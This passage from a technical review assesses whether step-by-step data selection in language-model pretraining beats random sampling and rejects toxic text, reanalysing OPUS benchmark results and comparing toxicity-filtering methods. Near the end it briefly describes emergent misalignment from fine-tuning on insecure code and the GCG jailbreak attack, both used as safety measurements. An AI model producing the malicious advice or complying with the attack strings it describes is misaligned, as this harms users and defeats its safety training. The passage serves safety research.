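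These methods should treat the three texts much as the utility score does, since they estimate the same quantity. Random characters would probably get a low prediction, because training on them doesn't help the model predict the reference set. A training step on the insult would barely change the model, so its predicted effect should be close to zero, which could still rank it above a text that makes the model worse on the reference set. The essay could score well if its long, grammatical sentences resemble the reference texts. Group-MATES would select fewer near-copies of the essay, but because they are repetitive, not because they are hateful. MATES samples at random for its first 10,000 steps, so all three texts could enter training before it has scored anything.

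### Dropping the easiest texts and tokens

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, returned to selecting data by difficulty, without a reference model or held-out set. Their method starts by running each text through only the first layer or few layers of the model, which takes little compute, and drops the texts that look easiest. It then runs the full model on the rest and leaves the easiest tokens out of the loss.

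One version measures difficulty by loss and the other by entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The two can disagree. If a model is 99% sure of the wrong token, the entropy is low but the loss is high, so only the loss version would mark the token as difficult.

ESLM sets its cut-off using "value at risk", a measure from finance for the level that losses exceed only in a given share of the worst cases. A setting, α, fixes the share to drop at each step, and Bal and colleagues recommend a value between 0.1 and 0.2. At α = 0.1, the program keeps 90% of the texts and then 90% of their tokens, or 81% of all tokens. Dropping so little limits the harm from noise, because even if the program keeps every random character, their share of the training data grows by less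 than a quarter. A rule that keeps only the hardest tenth could multiply that share by ten.

In pretraining runs with GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, ESLM reached a target loss with fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training, saving up to 22.5% for the 350-million model. But it took longer because current chips handle irregular subsets of tokens inefficiently. The smallest model needed 9.9 to 11.7 hours, compared with 5.3 for ordinary training. Bal and colleagues also found ESLM nearly twice as fast as Rho-1 and more than eight times as fast as GREATS, which was much slower here than its developers' own speed tests would suggest.

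Both versions would keep the random characters and the essay, and drop most or all of the insult. On the essay, the loss version differs sharply from Rho-1 with a curated reference. If a hateful word is unexpected in an otherwise predictable sentence, the loss version is especially likely to train on it, while Rho-1 would tend to leave it out. The entropy version might also leave it out if the model was confident that a different word would follow.

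### Weighting texts instead of dropping them

The program can also keep every text and weight some more heavily in the update. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that selection is a special case of weighting in which rejected texts have a weight of zero.

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, set the weights by current loss. The program rescales the losses in a batch to a number h between −1 and 1 and turns that into a score s in one of three ways:

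- LinUpper, s = min(h + 1, 1), gives easy texts less weight and caps the weight of hard ones.
- Quadratic, s = 1 − h², favours texts of middling difficulty.
- Extremes, s = |h|, favours the easiest and the hardest.

Each text's weight is then proportional to exp(s/r). The setting r starts high, which makes the weights almost equal, and falls as training proceeds. The cap in LinUpper keeps outliers from dominating. A theorem in the paper supports giving less weight to low-loss texts, as long as no text gets more than twice its equal share. However, the theorem assumes a much simpler loss surface than a language model has. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the most consistent gains also came from giving low-loss texts less weight.

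With r = 1 and a batch of only the three imagined texts, the weights would be:

| Text | LinUpper | Quadratic | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 43% | 21% | 42% |
| Crude insult | 16% | 21% | 42% |
| Hateful essay | 41% | 58% | 16% |

Quadratic handles the random characters best but gives the hateful essay more than half of the total weight, because the essay is neither very easy nor very hard to predict. LinUpper gives the essay almost the same weight as the random characters.

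Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, presented ADAPT, which weights training texts by similarity. According to the summary in *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for methods of this kind, ADAPT compares a numerical representation of each text with those of a small validation set. Zhao and colleagues argue that removing texts reduces diversity, and report that models trained with ADAPT generalise better across benchmarks than models trained on data selected beforehand, for the same amount of computation.

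ADAPT would probably give random characters a low weight, since they resemble nothing in a sensible validation set. It could also give the insult a low weight for being unlike the validation texts, however well the model predicts it. The essay's weight is less certain. If the validation set contains essays on history or politics, a hateful one on the same subject might be similar enough to get a high weight.

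Weighting fits the safety argument poorly, because that argument is about a model that never learns toxic patterns. A model trained with weighting still learns from every text with a weight above zero, only more slowly from those with lower weights.

### What model builders do

Recent accounts from model builders describe choosing data before the main training run. Marin, an open project to build language models, published its pipeline in September 2026. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) explains that the pipeline started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion tokens in documents that contained benchmark answers. It then sorted the rest into 40 topics and five quality bands, making 200 groups.

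To decide how often to sample from each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the proportions. They used the regression to choose a mixture for the large run, without scoring individual texts at each step. The hateful essay's fluency could put it in a higher quality band than the crude insult. Held also defends keeping some low-quality documents, because much of what a model encounters in use will be messy.

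Reflection AI likewise prepared Beam's pretraining data by curating web pages, code and scientific documents and removing duplicates and test material. Wang and colleagues say that most pipelines still rely on static filters or on online rules that use only gradients. The results for the methods in this section all come from research experiments, not from a large developer's production run. The experiments by Lin, Sow and their colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters.

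## Whether step-by-step selection beats random sampling

The first premise of the safety argument is that training on the most useful texts at each step produces a better model than training on random ones. OPUS tests this most directly, because it selects individual texts at every step of pretraining from scratch. Its results favour selection, but by less than the best-known figures suggest. Several other methods have failed to beat random sampling.

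### How the OPUS experiments worked

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) from scratch. They gave every method 30 billion update tokens, the tokens a model learns from. OPUS keeps half of each buffer, so it had to draw about 60 billion candidate tokens. For comparison, the team also trained models on 60 billion randomly sampled tokens, which takes twice the computation.

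They also compared OPUS with two other online methods (GREATS and the rule that keeps the texts with the highest current loss) and with five static filters. Each static filter scored the whole pool once and selected a fixed set of 30 billion tokens.

The training text came from two corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb pool contained 3 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages. FineWeb-Edu contained educational pages with quality scores from 3 to 5, which the team split into a medium-quality pool (score 3, 120 billion tokens) and a higher-quality pool (scores 4 and 5, 80 billion tokens).

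The trained models were then tested on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, commonsense and language understanding. Base models are bad at answering with a letter, so for most tests the program computed the loss on each answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Models this small don't do well. Guessing would average about 34% across the ten tests, and GPT-2 XL averaged 40.29% after training on random FineWeb text with the Muon optimizer.

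### One small test supplies most of the best-known gain

With OPUS, the same model averaged 41.75%, a gain of 1.46 points, and training took 4.7% longer. Random sampling reached only 41.29%, even with twice as many tokens.

Most of the gain comes from one test, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), in which a model must work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WSC score rose from 36.54% to 48.08%, while the other nine scores rose by only 0.34 points on average. All ten tests count equally, so WSC contributed 1.15 points of the 1.46-point average gain.

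WSC is also a very small test. It almost certainly has 104 questions, because every reported score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 104. The rise from 36.54% to 48.08% would then be a rise from 38 correct answers to 50, which is still fewer than the 52 expected from guessing between two options on each question.

The starting score of 38 is too far below 52 to be plausibly explained by bad luck. Of the 40 models in the FineWeb comparison, 39 got exactly 38 or 40 answers right, whatever their training data. The most likely explanation is that nearly all of them favoured the same kind of answer regardless of the sentence. The OPUS model seems to have stopped doing this without learning to solve the problems.

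Leaving out WSC changes the ranking:

| GPT-2 XL with Muon on FineWeb | All ten tests | Without WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 billion tokens | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| OPUS, greedy choice | 40.49 | 40.92 |
| OPUS, standard proxy set | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| OPUS | 41.75 | 41.05 |
| QuRating (static filter) | 40.72 | 41.18 |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | 41.29 | 41.61 |

OPUS beats random sampling with the same number of tokens but does worse than random sampling with twice as many. It also does slightly worse than QuRating, a static filter that rates the quality of each text before training. If a static filter does as well as online selection, a developer has less reason to score texts during training.

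Leaving out WSC also weakens the evidence for two of OPUS's design choices. The first is weighted random drawing. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues reported that it gained 1.46 points over random sampling, while always taking the highest-scoring texts gained only 0.20. Without WSC, the gains are 0.34 and 0.22. The second is matching the proxy set to the benchmarks, as in Bench-Proxy. The table's "standard proxy set", which the team did not match to the benchmarks, had a lower average than Bench-Proxy across all ten tests but a higher one across the nine without WSC, so this experiment doesn't show that matching helps.

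A gain of 0.34 points could still be worthwhile. Doubling the random run from 30 to 60 billion tokens raised the nine-test average by 0.90 points. If scores rise at that rate with each doubling, OPUS helped about as much as 30% more tokens would. That would be a large benefit for 4.7% more time, if the difference is real and not an accident of one training run.

### The other settings

OPUS also beat random sampling in every other setting where both methods drew from the same pool:

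| Pool | Model and optimizer | Random | OPUS | Gain | Gain without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.25 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| FineWeb | Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 41.43 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| FineWeb | XL, Muon | 40.29 | 41.75 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| FineWeb | XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 41.01 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| FineWeb-Edu, score 3 | Large, Muon | 41.17 | 41.72 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| FineWeb-Edu, score 3 | XL, Muon | 41.81 | 44.99 | 3.18 | 1.51 |
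| FineWeb-Edu, scores 4–5 | Large, Muon | 41.28 | 42.04 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| FineWeb-Edu, scores 4–5 | XL, Muon | 41.92 | 42.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

This consistency is better evidence than any single row. All eight gains remain positive without WSC, and they average about 0.8 points. If selection made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability that all eight would favour OPUS would be 1 in 256. The true probability is higher because the comparisons share a design and a set of tests, but chance alone still seems an unlikely explanation.

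GPT-2 Large with AdamW gives the clearest result. OPUS improved nine of its ten scores and also beat random sampling that used twice as many tokens by almost two points. For GPT-2 XL on FineWeb, however, random sampling with twice as many tokens beat OPUS with either optimizer when WSC is excluded.

OPUS's gain over random sampling shows no clear pattern with model size. Excluding WSC, the gain on FineWeb was smaller for the larger model with both optimizers, as were the gains from MATES and Group-MATES. On the mid-quality FineWeb-Edu pool, the larger model gained much more than the smaller one. These figures are not enough to predict how OPUS would affect a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

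Wang and colleagues emphasise that OPUS scored 44.99% using the middling pool, while the best rival with the same token budget scored 42.27% using the better one. WSC inflates OPUS's score here too, because OPUS answered 57 questions correctly, compared with 38 for random sampling from the same pool. The middling pool was also only a slight handicap by this measure, since random sampling scored 41.81% with it and 41.92% with the better pool.

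The published settings may slightly overstate OPUS's advantage. For GPT-2 Large with Muon, the team tried seven combinations of buffer size, temperature and compression, and adopted the one with the best average on these same tests, 40.25%. All seven averaged 39.78%, barely above the 39.72% for random sampling, and two scored below random sampling.

One of those two used 16,384 compressed entries per layer instead of 8,192. More entries should make the scores more accurate, but the result was 0.91 points worse. Run-to-run variation is the most natural explanation, and variation that large would exceed most of the gains in the table. The results tables give one score per method and no range over repeated runs.

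The other online methods did worse than OPUS. On FineWeb, the highest-loss rule did worse than random sampling in all four settings, and GREATS did so in three. Choosing texts during training therefore does not guarantee an improvement over random sampling, even when the method uses gradients to choose them.

### Loss, unfamiliar tests and a larger model

Loss usually gives a steadier comparison than small multiple-choice tests because every token contributes to it. The team measured it on 1,000 held-out documents from each of ten subject areas, such as health, law and science. After training on FineWeb with Muon, GPT-2 Large had an average loss of 3.35 with OPUS and 3.38 with random sampling, while GPT-2 XL had 3.26 with OPUS and 3.37 with random sampling. The paper labels these values as perplexity, a related measure, but their size is consistent with loss. OPUS had the lower loss in every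 subject area for both models.

The highest-loss rule, which needs no gradients, reached a loss of 3.28 on GPT-2 XL, close to that of OPUS. But its average score on the ten tests was 39.82%, lower than random sampling's. A model can therefore get better at predicting web text without getting better at the tests.

The randomly trained GPT-2 XL may also have been an unusually weak run. Nearly doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only 0.01 under random sampling, but by 0.10 under the highest-loss rule. Six further tests that were not used to build the proxy set also suggest a weak baseline. OPUS averaged 40.07% on them and random sampling 38.09%, but six of the seven other methods also beat random sampling, as would be expected if the random run were weak. Only repeated runs could rule out this explanation.

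The talk also reports that, on FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 XL with OPUS needed about 17 billion tokens to reach the loss that random sampling reached after 60 billion. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of the data pool, because OPUS drew from the middling pages and the random run from the better ones. The held-out text came from FineWeb-Edu as a whole. If that text was mostly middling pages, as the corpus is, OPUS had the more relevant training data.

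The largest model Wang and colleagues tested was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on SciencePedia, a collection of scientific text, and tested it on two sets of science questions. The model did better after 0.5 billion tokens with OPUS than after 3 billion tokens of ordinary training, which they describe as a sixfold gain in data efficiency.

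The Qwen3-8B-Base experiment is encouraging evidence that the method works on a more capable model, but it concerns adapting a model to a narrow subject. The model had already completed its original pretraining and learned whatever harmful patterns that text contained, so the experiment cannot show what happens when online selection is used from the start of pretraining.

### Earlier methods at equal time

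A method that needs fewer training steps may not be faster if each step takes longer. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, compared training methods by time instead of steps. They gave every method the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one reference machine, so that differences in hardware wouldn't affect the comparison.

Two of the methods select data during training. Selective backprop is more likely to keep an example the higher its loss ranks among recent examples. RHO-loss scores each example by subtracting a reference model's loss from the current model's loss. The team used both to pretrain a version of BERT with 120 million parameters. This pretraining is of a somewhat different kind, because BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next token.

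They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO-loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Selection did clearly worse than ordinary training in the short runs and no better in the long ones. On SuperGLUE, a harder collection of tasks, the two selection methods and ordinary training scored within 0.2 points of one another after 24 hours. Neither selection method beat ordinary training on validation loss for any of the three training corpora. Ordinary training matched selection on the fine-tuned tasks even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the extra time that selection takes. These results are disappointing for RHO-loss, which had needed 18 times fewer steps than random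 sampling on noisy photographs of clothes.

They also found a common flaw in earlier comparisons. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and a model performs best only once the rate is almost zero. If a new method finishes early and researchers compare it with a baseline halfway through its schedule, the baseline looks worse than it would if they had planned a shorter run. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget and a learning-rate schedule that ends when the budget runs out.

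The main OPUS comparisons meet this standard fairly well. The models had equal token budgets, and the scores come from the end of training. OPUS took 4.7% longer, so an equal-time comparison would give random sampling about 1.4 billion more tokens. Doubling the tokens on FineWeb added 0.3 to 1.0 points, which suggests that the extra tokens would add less than 0.1 points.

The 2023 failures therefore don't refute OPUS, which uses a different signal and has much lower overhead. But they show that an apparent advantage can easily disappear under a stricter test, and nobody outside the OPUS team appears to have run such a test on OPUS.

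### Selecting from text that is already clean

Selection helps less when a pool contains little bad text. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested this with ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already curated from web pages. All their methods chose texts before training, so the experiment tested only static selection.

They compared random sampling with three human-designed pipelines: a quality classifier, a filter that keeps texts of medium difficulty, and RegMix, which adjusts the proportions of different topics. Each method selected about 2.6% of the documents. They then trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, three times each.

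Random sampling had a lower validation loss than all three pipelines at every size. However, the validation text was also a random sample of ClimbMix, so it had the same mixture of topics and styles as the randomly sampled training data, which gives random sampling an advantage.

CORE, an average over 22 tests, avoids that problem. Random sampling beat the human-designed pipelines in 12 of 15 comparisons. At the largest model size, random sampling scored 26.1 points, compared with 25.7 for RegMix, 25.4 for the difficulty filter and 24.7 for the quality classifier. Two of the pipelines clearly did better than random sampling, but only at 286 million parameters.

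Meng and colleagues also let an AI agent search for selection rules by writing programs, training small models on the chosen texts and revising the programs. The best rule for CORE raised the largest model's score to 27.3. On validation loss, the agent's best rules beat random sampling by less than 0.2% at the four smaller sizes and did worse than it at the largest.

Both of the agent's best rules relied heavily on chance. One filled a third of the training set with randomly sampled documents and the other filled half, and both added random noise to the scores before choosing the rest. OPUS also draws texts at random, giving higher-scoring texts better odds. Where selection helps, it may therefore work best as an adjustment to random sampling. This complicates the safety argument, because harmful documents are as likely as any others to enter the randomly sampled share of the training set.

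The repeated runs also show roughly how noisy such averages are. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, changing only the random seed gave standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.3 CORE points. These points are not directly comparable with the percentages for OPUS, because CORE adjusts each score for guessing, which enlarges differences. Still, a half-point gain from one pair of runs would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

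### When discarding text stops paying

All these experiments had far more text available than the models were trained on. The 30 billion tokens in an OPUS run are 1% of its FineWeb pool, so a rejected page was easy to replace. If a developer had enough computation to train on the whole pool several times, rejecting a page would mean losing whatever the model could have learned from it.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that situation on a small scale. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

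| Static filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Contains common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| Written in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models on each version for many lengths of time, up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the full sample. They measured the average loss on three other collections: cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing.

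Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough training steps, and it did so sooner in larger models. The result is more convincing because the test text was clean and educational pages, which should, if anything, favour the filters.

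DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, too few for any large model, which might explain why it did worse than the unfiltered sample. The team ran it again with 100 million tokens, and it still did worse.

The team also added junk text on purpose. Strings of invented words made little difference to the larger models, but pages with their words in random order surprisingly helped. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better when the team added shuffled pages totalling several times the original sample. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently use that information without learning to write scrambled sentences, while a small model has less capacity to keep the two kinds of text separate.

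The computation needed for unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb depends on the size of the pool. With a pool of 10 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters had to read the whole pool about ten times. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations here, only about twice as many as one of the GPT-2 XL runs with OPUS.

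Mohri and colleagues estimate about 10³⁰ operations for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in their source. This is a long extrapolation from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and it covers only the comparison with RefinedWeb. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The estimate is more than 10,000 times higher. Developers with web-scale data may therefore still benefit from choosing text, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

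Developers with little text, for example in a rare language or a specialised field, could reach the crossover much sooner. Online selection might suit them better than a static filter, because it can select a page that it rejected at an earlier step. Mohri and colleagues did not test any online method, so this is a guess.

Their main measure is loss, which only partly indicates how well a finished model performs. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, although their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

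Mohri and colleagues did not measure harm either. A model trained on unfiltered web pages might predict educational text very well and still produce abuse when prompted to. Each of the five filters also removed about half of the tokens or more, whereas toxic pages make up only about 2% to 4% of common web corpora. Removing only those pages would take away much less training text, so the experiments give no strong reason to keep them. But if computation does catch up with the supply of text, developers will no longer have an efficiency reason to filter, and safety would be their only reason to exclude harmful pages.

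## Whether a usefulness score rejects harmful text

The second premise of the safety argument is that the scores used to select data reject harmful text. The direct evidence for this is one small demonstration in the OPUS paper, where the rejected texts differed from the accepted ones in much more than toxicity. The utility formula gives no general reason to expect useful text to be harmless. Selection can reduce harm when researchers design the target to account for it, but they have done this in fine-tuning or with scores computed before training, not with online selection during pretraining.

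### The toxic-document test

In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues describe a test on a single buffer of 32 texts. Some were clean pages from FineWeb-Edu. The rest were junk email from the Enron spam-filtering collection and online comments from Jigsaw's 2017 competition on detecting abuse. The team scored the buffer once with a saved copy of a model and did no training. OPUS kept well-formed educational prose and rejected texts such as pharmacy adverts and automatic messages about undelivered email.

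The conference paper's abstract concludes only that the score has "potential" as a static filter. Neither the abstract nor the talk gives the share of toxic texts the score caught or the share of clean texts it wrongly rejected.

Both rates matter because clean pages can far outnumber toxic ones. If a filter catches 90% of toxic pages and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones, then from 1,000 web pages, 40 of them toxic, it would remove 36 toxic pages and 48 clean ones. A buffer of 32 texts is also too small to measure these rates well. If 16 of the texts were toxic and the score rejected all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 17% at the usual 95% confidence level.

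A bigger problem is that the toxic and clean texts were different kinds of writing. Pharmacy adverts and mail-server messages are junk rather than hateful, insulting or threatening text, and an ordinary quality filter would probably reject them too. If the test used the same exam-like proxy pages as the main experiments, educational prose had an advantage over email, whatever the email's tone. Forum comments are also short, informal and full of spelling mistakes, so a score that measured only resemblance to a textbook could have produced the same result.

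A fairer test would compare texts that differ only in hostility. The Jigsaw data would allow this, because it contains both polite and abusive comments from the same discussions. A harder test would compare a fluent hateful essay with an equally fluent essay on the same subject that isn't hateful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) separated quality from toxicity by using one classifier for quality and another, Perspective, for toxicity. It removed documents at several thresholds of each, and also tried inverse filters, which removed the highest-quality or the least toxic documents. This design lets researchers see what each property contributes.

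Wang and colleagues also did not run the comparison that matters most for safety, which is to train one model on the texts that the score kept and another on the full mixture, then measure how toxic each model is. Removing spam might not change how likely a model is to produce abuse. Because the scores came from one saved model, they can't show how OPUS would treat the same texts early in pretraining, when the model's gradients are very different.

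The main experiments don't fill this gap either, because none of their 16 benchmarks measures toxicity. The closest is AX-g, a set of pronoun questions designed to reveal gender bias, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy on it. All the models scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

### Scores for ordinary web pages

A more natural sample is Wang and colleagues' buffer of 32 ordinary web texts, the one with the origami guide and the wedding venues. None of the openings contains overt abuse, but one text, an article about the types of women's underwear that men supposedly love, has a leering tone. OPUS scored it 0.0046, the joint seventh highest, and kept it. OPUS passed over three texts that scored slightly lower: an account of the Wannsee Conference, where Nazi officials coordinated the genocide of Europe's Jews, a page for parents about immunising babies against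 rotavirus, and an explanation of American civil rights law.

OPUS's choices from this buffer may have been close to random, so we can infer little from whether it kept any one text. GREATS chooses greedily, so its choices are more informative. It kept the three serious pages, but it also kept the underwear article, which it ranked seventh of 32. The highest-loss rule ranked the article eleventh and also kept it.

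This is a single article, and it is crude rather than hateful, so many toxicity filters might let it through. Despite its tone, two different gradient scores placed it in the top quarter of the buffer, as one would expect if the scores depend mainly on how well a text's language and subject match the proxy set.

### How a useful text can also be hostile

A small example shows the gap in the logic. Suppose a model has three parameters. The first two affect how well it predicts the proxy set. The third controls hostile tone and has no effect on how well the model predicts the proxy set, so the proxy gradient is, say, (2, 1, 0).

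Two candidate texts have the updates (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 3). They teach the model the same useful thing, but the second also moves it toward hostility. With η = 0.5, the usefulness term gives

0.5 × (2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2.0

for the first text and

0.5 × (2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 3 × 0) = 2.0

for the second. The zero in the proxy gradient cancels the hostile part of the update, however large it is. The redundancy term doesn't separate the two texts either. Once the program has chosen the polite text, both a second copy of it and the hostile text fall to a score of 1.0.

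One reasonable defence of the premise is that the third coordinate of a real proxy gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero. If the proxy pages are civil, a model that expects insults may predict those pages slightly worse. The proxy gradient might then be (2, 1, −0.2), which would lower the hostile text's score to 1.7. This effect may explain some of the rejections in the OPUS test, but it depends on which pages happen to be in the proxy set. If a few hostile pages slipped in and made the third coordinate +0.2, the hostile text would score 2.3, more than the polite text.

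The accidental penalty may also shrink as models grow. Mohri and colleagues' larger models seemed to keep shuffled pages separate from ordinary text. A large model might do the same with abuse, by learning to predict insults on a hostile forum and courtesy in a textbook. Its loss on the textbook would then barely depend on how much abuse it had learned. This is an inference from shuffled text, and none of these experiments tested it with abuse.

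The direct remedy is to add a second target. Take a small set of toxic texts and compute the same score on it. Call this U_tox. It estimates how much better the model would get at predicting toxic text after one step on the candidate, so a developer wants it to be low. The combined score is

U(z) − λ · U_tox(z)

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. If the gradient on the toxic set is (0, 0, 1) and λ = 0.5, the scores are:

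| Update | Score on the proxy set | Score on the toxic set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (2, 0, 3) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The polite text now scores higher. The extra computation should be modest, because the usefulness terms of both scores are dot products with the same update. The program can subtract λ times the toxic gradient from the proxy gradient once, then score every candidate against the result as before. The only addition at each step is a small batch of toxic texts.

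A lower score doesn't guarantee rejection. A harmless text with the update (0, 2.4, 0) scores 1.2, so the hostile text would still rank above it. With λ = 1, the hostile text would drop to 0.5 and rank below the harmless one. The developer therefore has to decide how much usefulness to give up to avoid a given amount of hostility, and can't determine this from the proxy set.

### Separating toxicity from ordinary language

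Real toxic text is harder to isolate than the example suggests, because most of a toxic sentence is ordinary language. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *IF-GUIDE* when they tried to find the training documents that make a model toxic. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training data. They then scored every training document by its influence on toxic output, removed those with the highest scores and retrained the model from scratch.

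Influence is similar to the usefulness term in OPUS and GREATS. It compares a document's gradient with the average gradient on a set of toxic examples, but it estimates the loss's curvature instead of replacing it with the identity matrix. The documents were scored before the second training run, so this was a static filter.

Filtering with the gradient-based score worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, but also made the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 21% worse. Coalson and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on text filtered with Detoxify, an ordinary toxicity classifier. The average toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation fell by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339. The results were also scored with Detoxify, which favours that filter. Even so, the classifier, which uses only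 the text, was better at choosing what to remove than the gradient-based score.

Coalson and colleagues trace part of the failure to common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", which often appear in high-influence documents. In the three-parameter example, the gradient on the toxic set is more like (1, 0.5, 1) than (0, 0, 1), since learning to predict insults also involves learning English. A long encyclopaedia article with the update (6, 0, 0) would then get a toxic score of 3.0, while the hostile text would get 2.5. A filter using this score would remove the encyclopaedia article first.

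They solved this by subtracting the average gradient on non-toxic examples. If that gradient is (1, 0.5, 0), the difference is (0, 0, 1). The article's score then falls to zero and the hostile text's score falls to 1.5. They also scored single tokens instead of whole documents, because a few toxic sentences can go unnoticed in a long, otherwise harmless page.

Even with these changes, taking the tokens with the highest scores worked poorly in early experiments. The final method therefore favours documents in which many tokens have high scores, and adds the tokens on either side of each high-scoring token. It marks at most 2% of all tokens as toxic. The amount of adjustment needed suggests that a general usefulness score may not reject toxicity unless it is designed to.

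### Choosing text that moves a model toward a target

Developers can also specify what they want more of. GOT-D, the method introduced in *Get More for Less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024), selects unlabelled texts for a short round of extra training on an existing model. It starts from a small set of texts that represents the target task. Unlike methods that look for the closest matches to this set, it also accounts for the data the model has already been trained on.

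The GOT-D paper describes a model trained on 99% cat examples and 1% dog examples, and a task that needs equal numbers of both. Choosing texts that match the task would give half cats and half dogs. GOT-D would choose only dogs, because the model already knows about cats.

To do this for real text, it measures the distance between two collections by optimal transport, which is the least total cost of rearranging one collection into the other. Let S be the pool of candidates, which stands in for the original pretraining data, and R the target set. GOT-D computes

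∂ OT(S, R) / ∂S

which shows how the distance would change if each candidate became more common in the pool. It then takes the texts with the most negative values, as these pull the pool toward the target fastest.

With 10,000 texts chosen in this way, Kang and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 by 30%. This is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen text can change a harmful tendency. The program can also choose from millions of candidates in less than an hour on one graphics processor. But GPT-2 had already learned from toxic web pages, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can partly correct toxicity after a model has learned it. The program also chose its texts only once, before fine-tuning began. The method reduced toxicity because the researchers gave it that task, so the result is not evidence that a target built from school and science questions would also reduce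 it.

### Tracing a loss of safety to its source

Training data that looks benign can still make a model less safe. A gradient score has an advantage over a content filter here because it measures a text's effect on the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a gradient score to search fine-tuning data for examples that weaken a model's safety training.

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of unsafe answers. It compresses each layer's gradient into 64 numbers and uses only the last four blocks of the model, which avoids most of the backward calculation. It also leaves out the correction for curvature, because the researchers only needed to rank the examples. These shortcuts let them process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

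Reddy and colleagues first tested whether gradients could connect two kinds of text that look nothing alike. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code can also make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar each example's gradient was to those of the model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

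A random insecure example outranked a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model. Scores that carried no information would give 50%. The Qwen result is only modestly better than chance, but the Mistral result is impressive for texts with so little in common on the surface.

Both figures come from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code. Online selection would have to recognise the dangerous examples before the model had learned from them, which may be harder. The researchers also report that gradients from one model don't always help identify another model's harmful answers.

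They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, nearly 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. They tested safety with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a dangerous request. Attack success fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. This was better than filtering with a language model as judge, and the models' abilities mostly stayed the same or improved.

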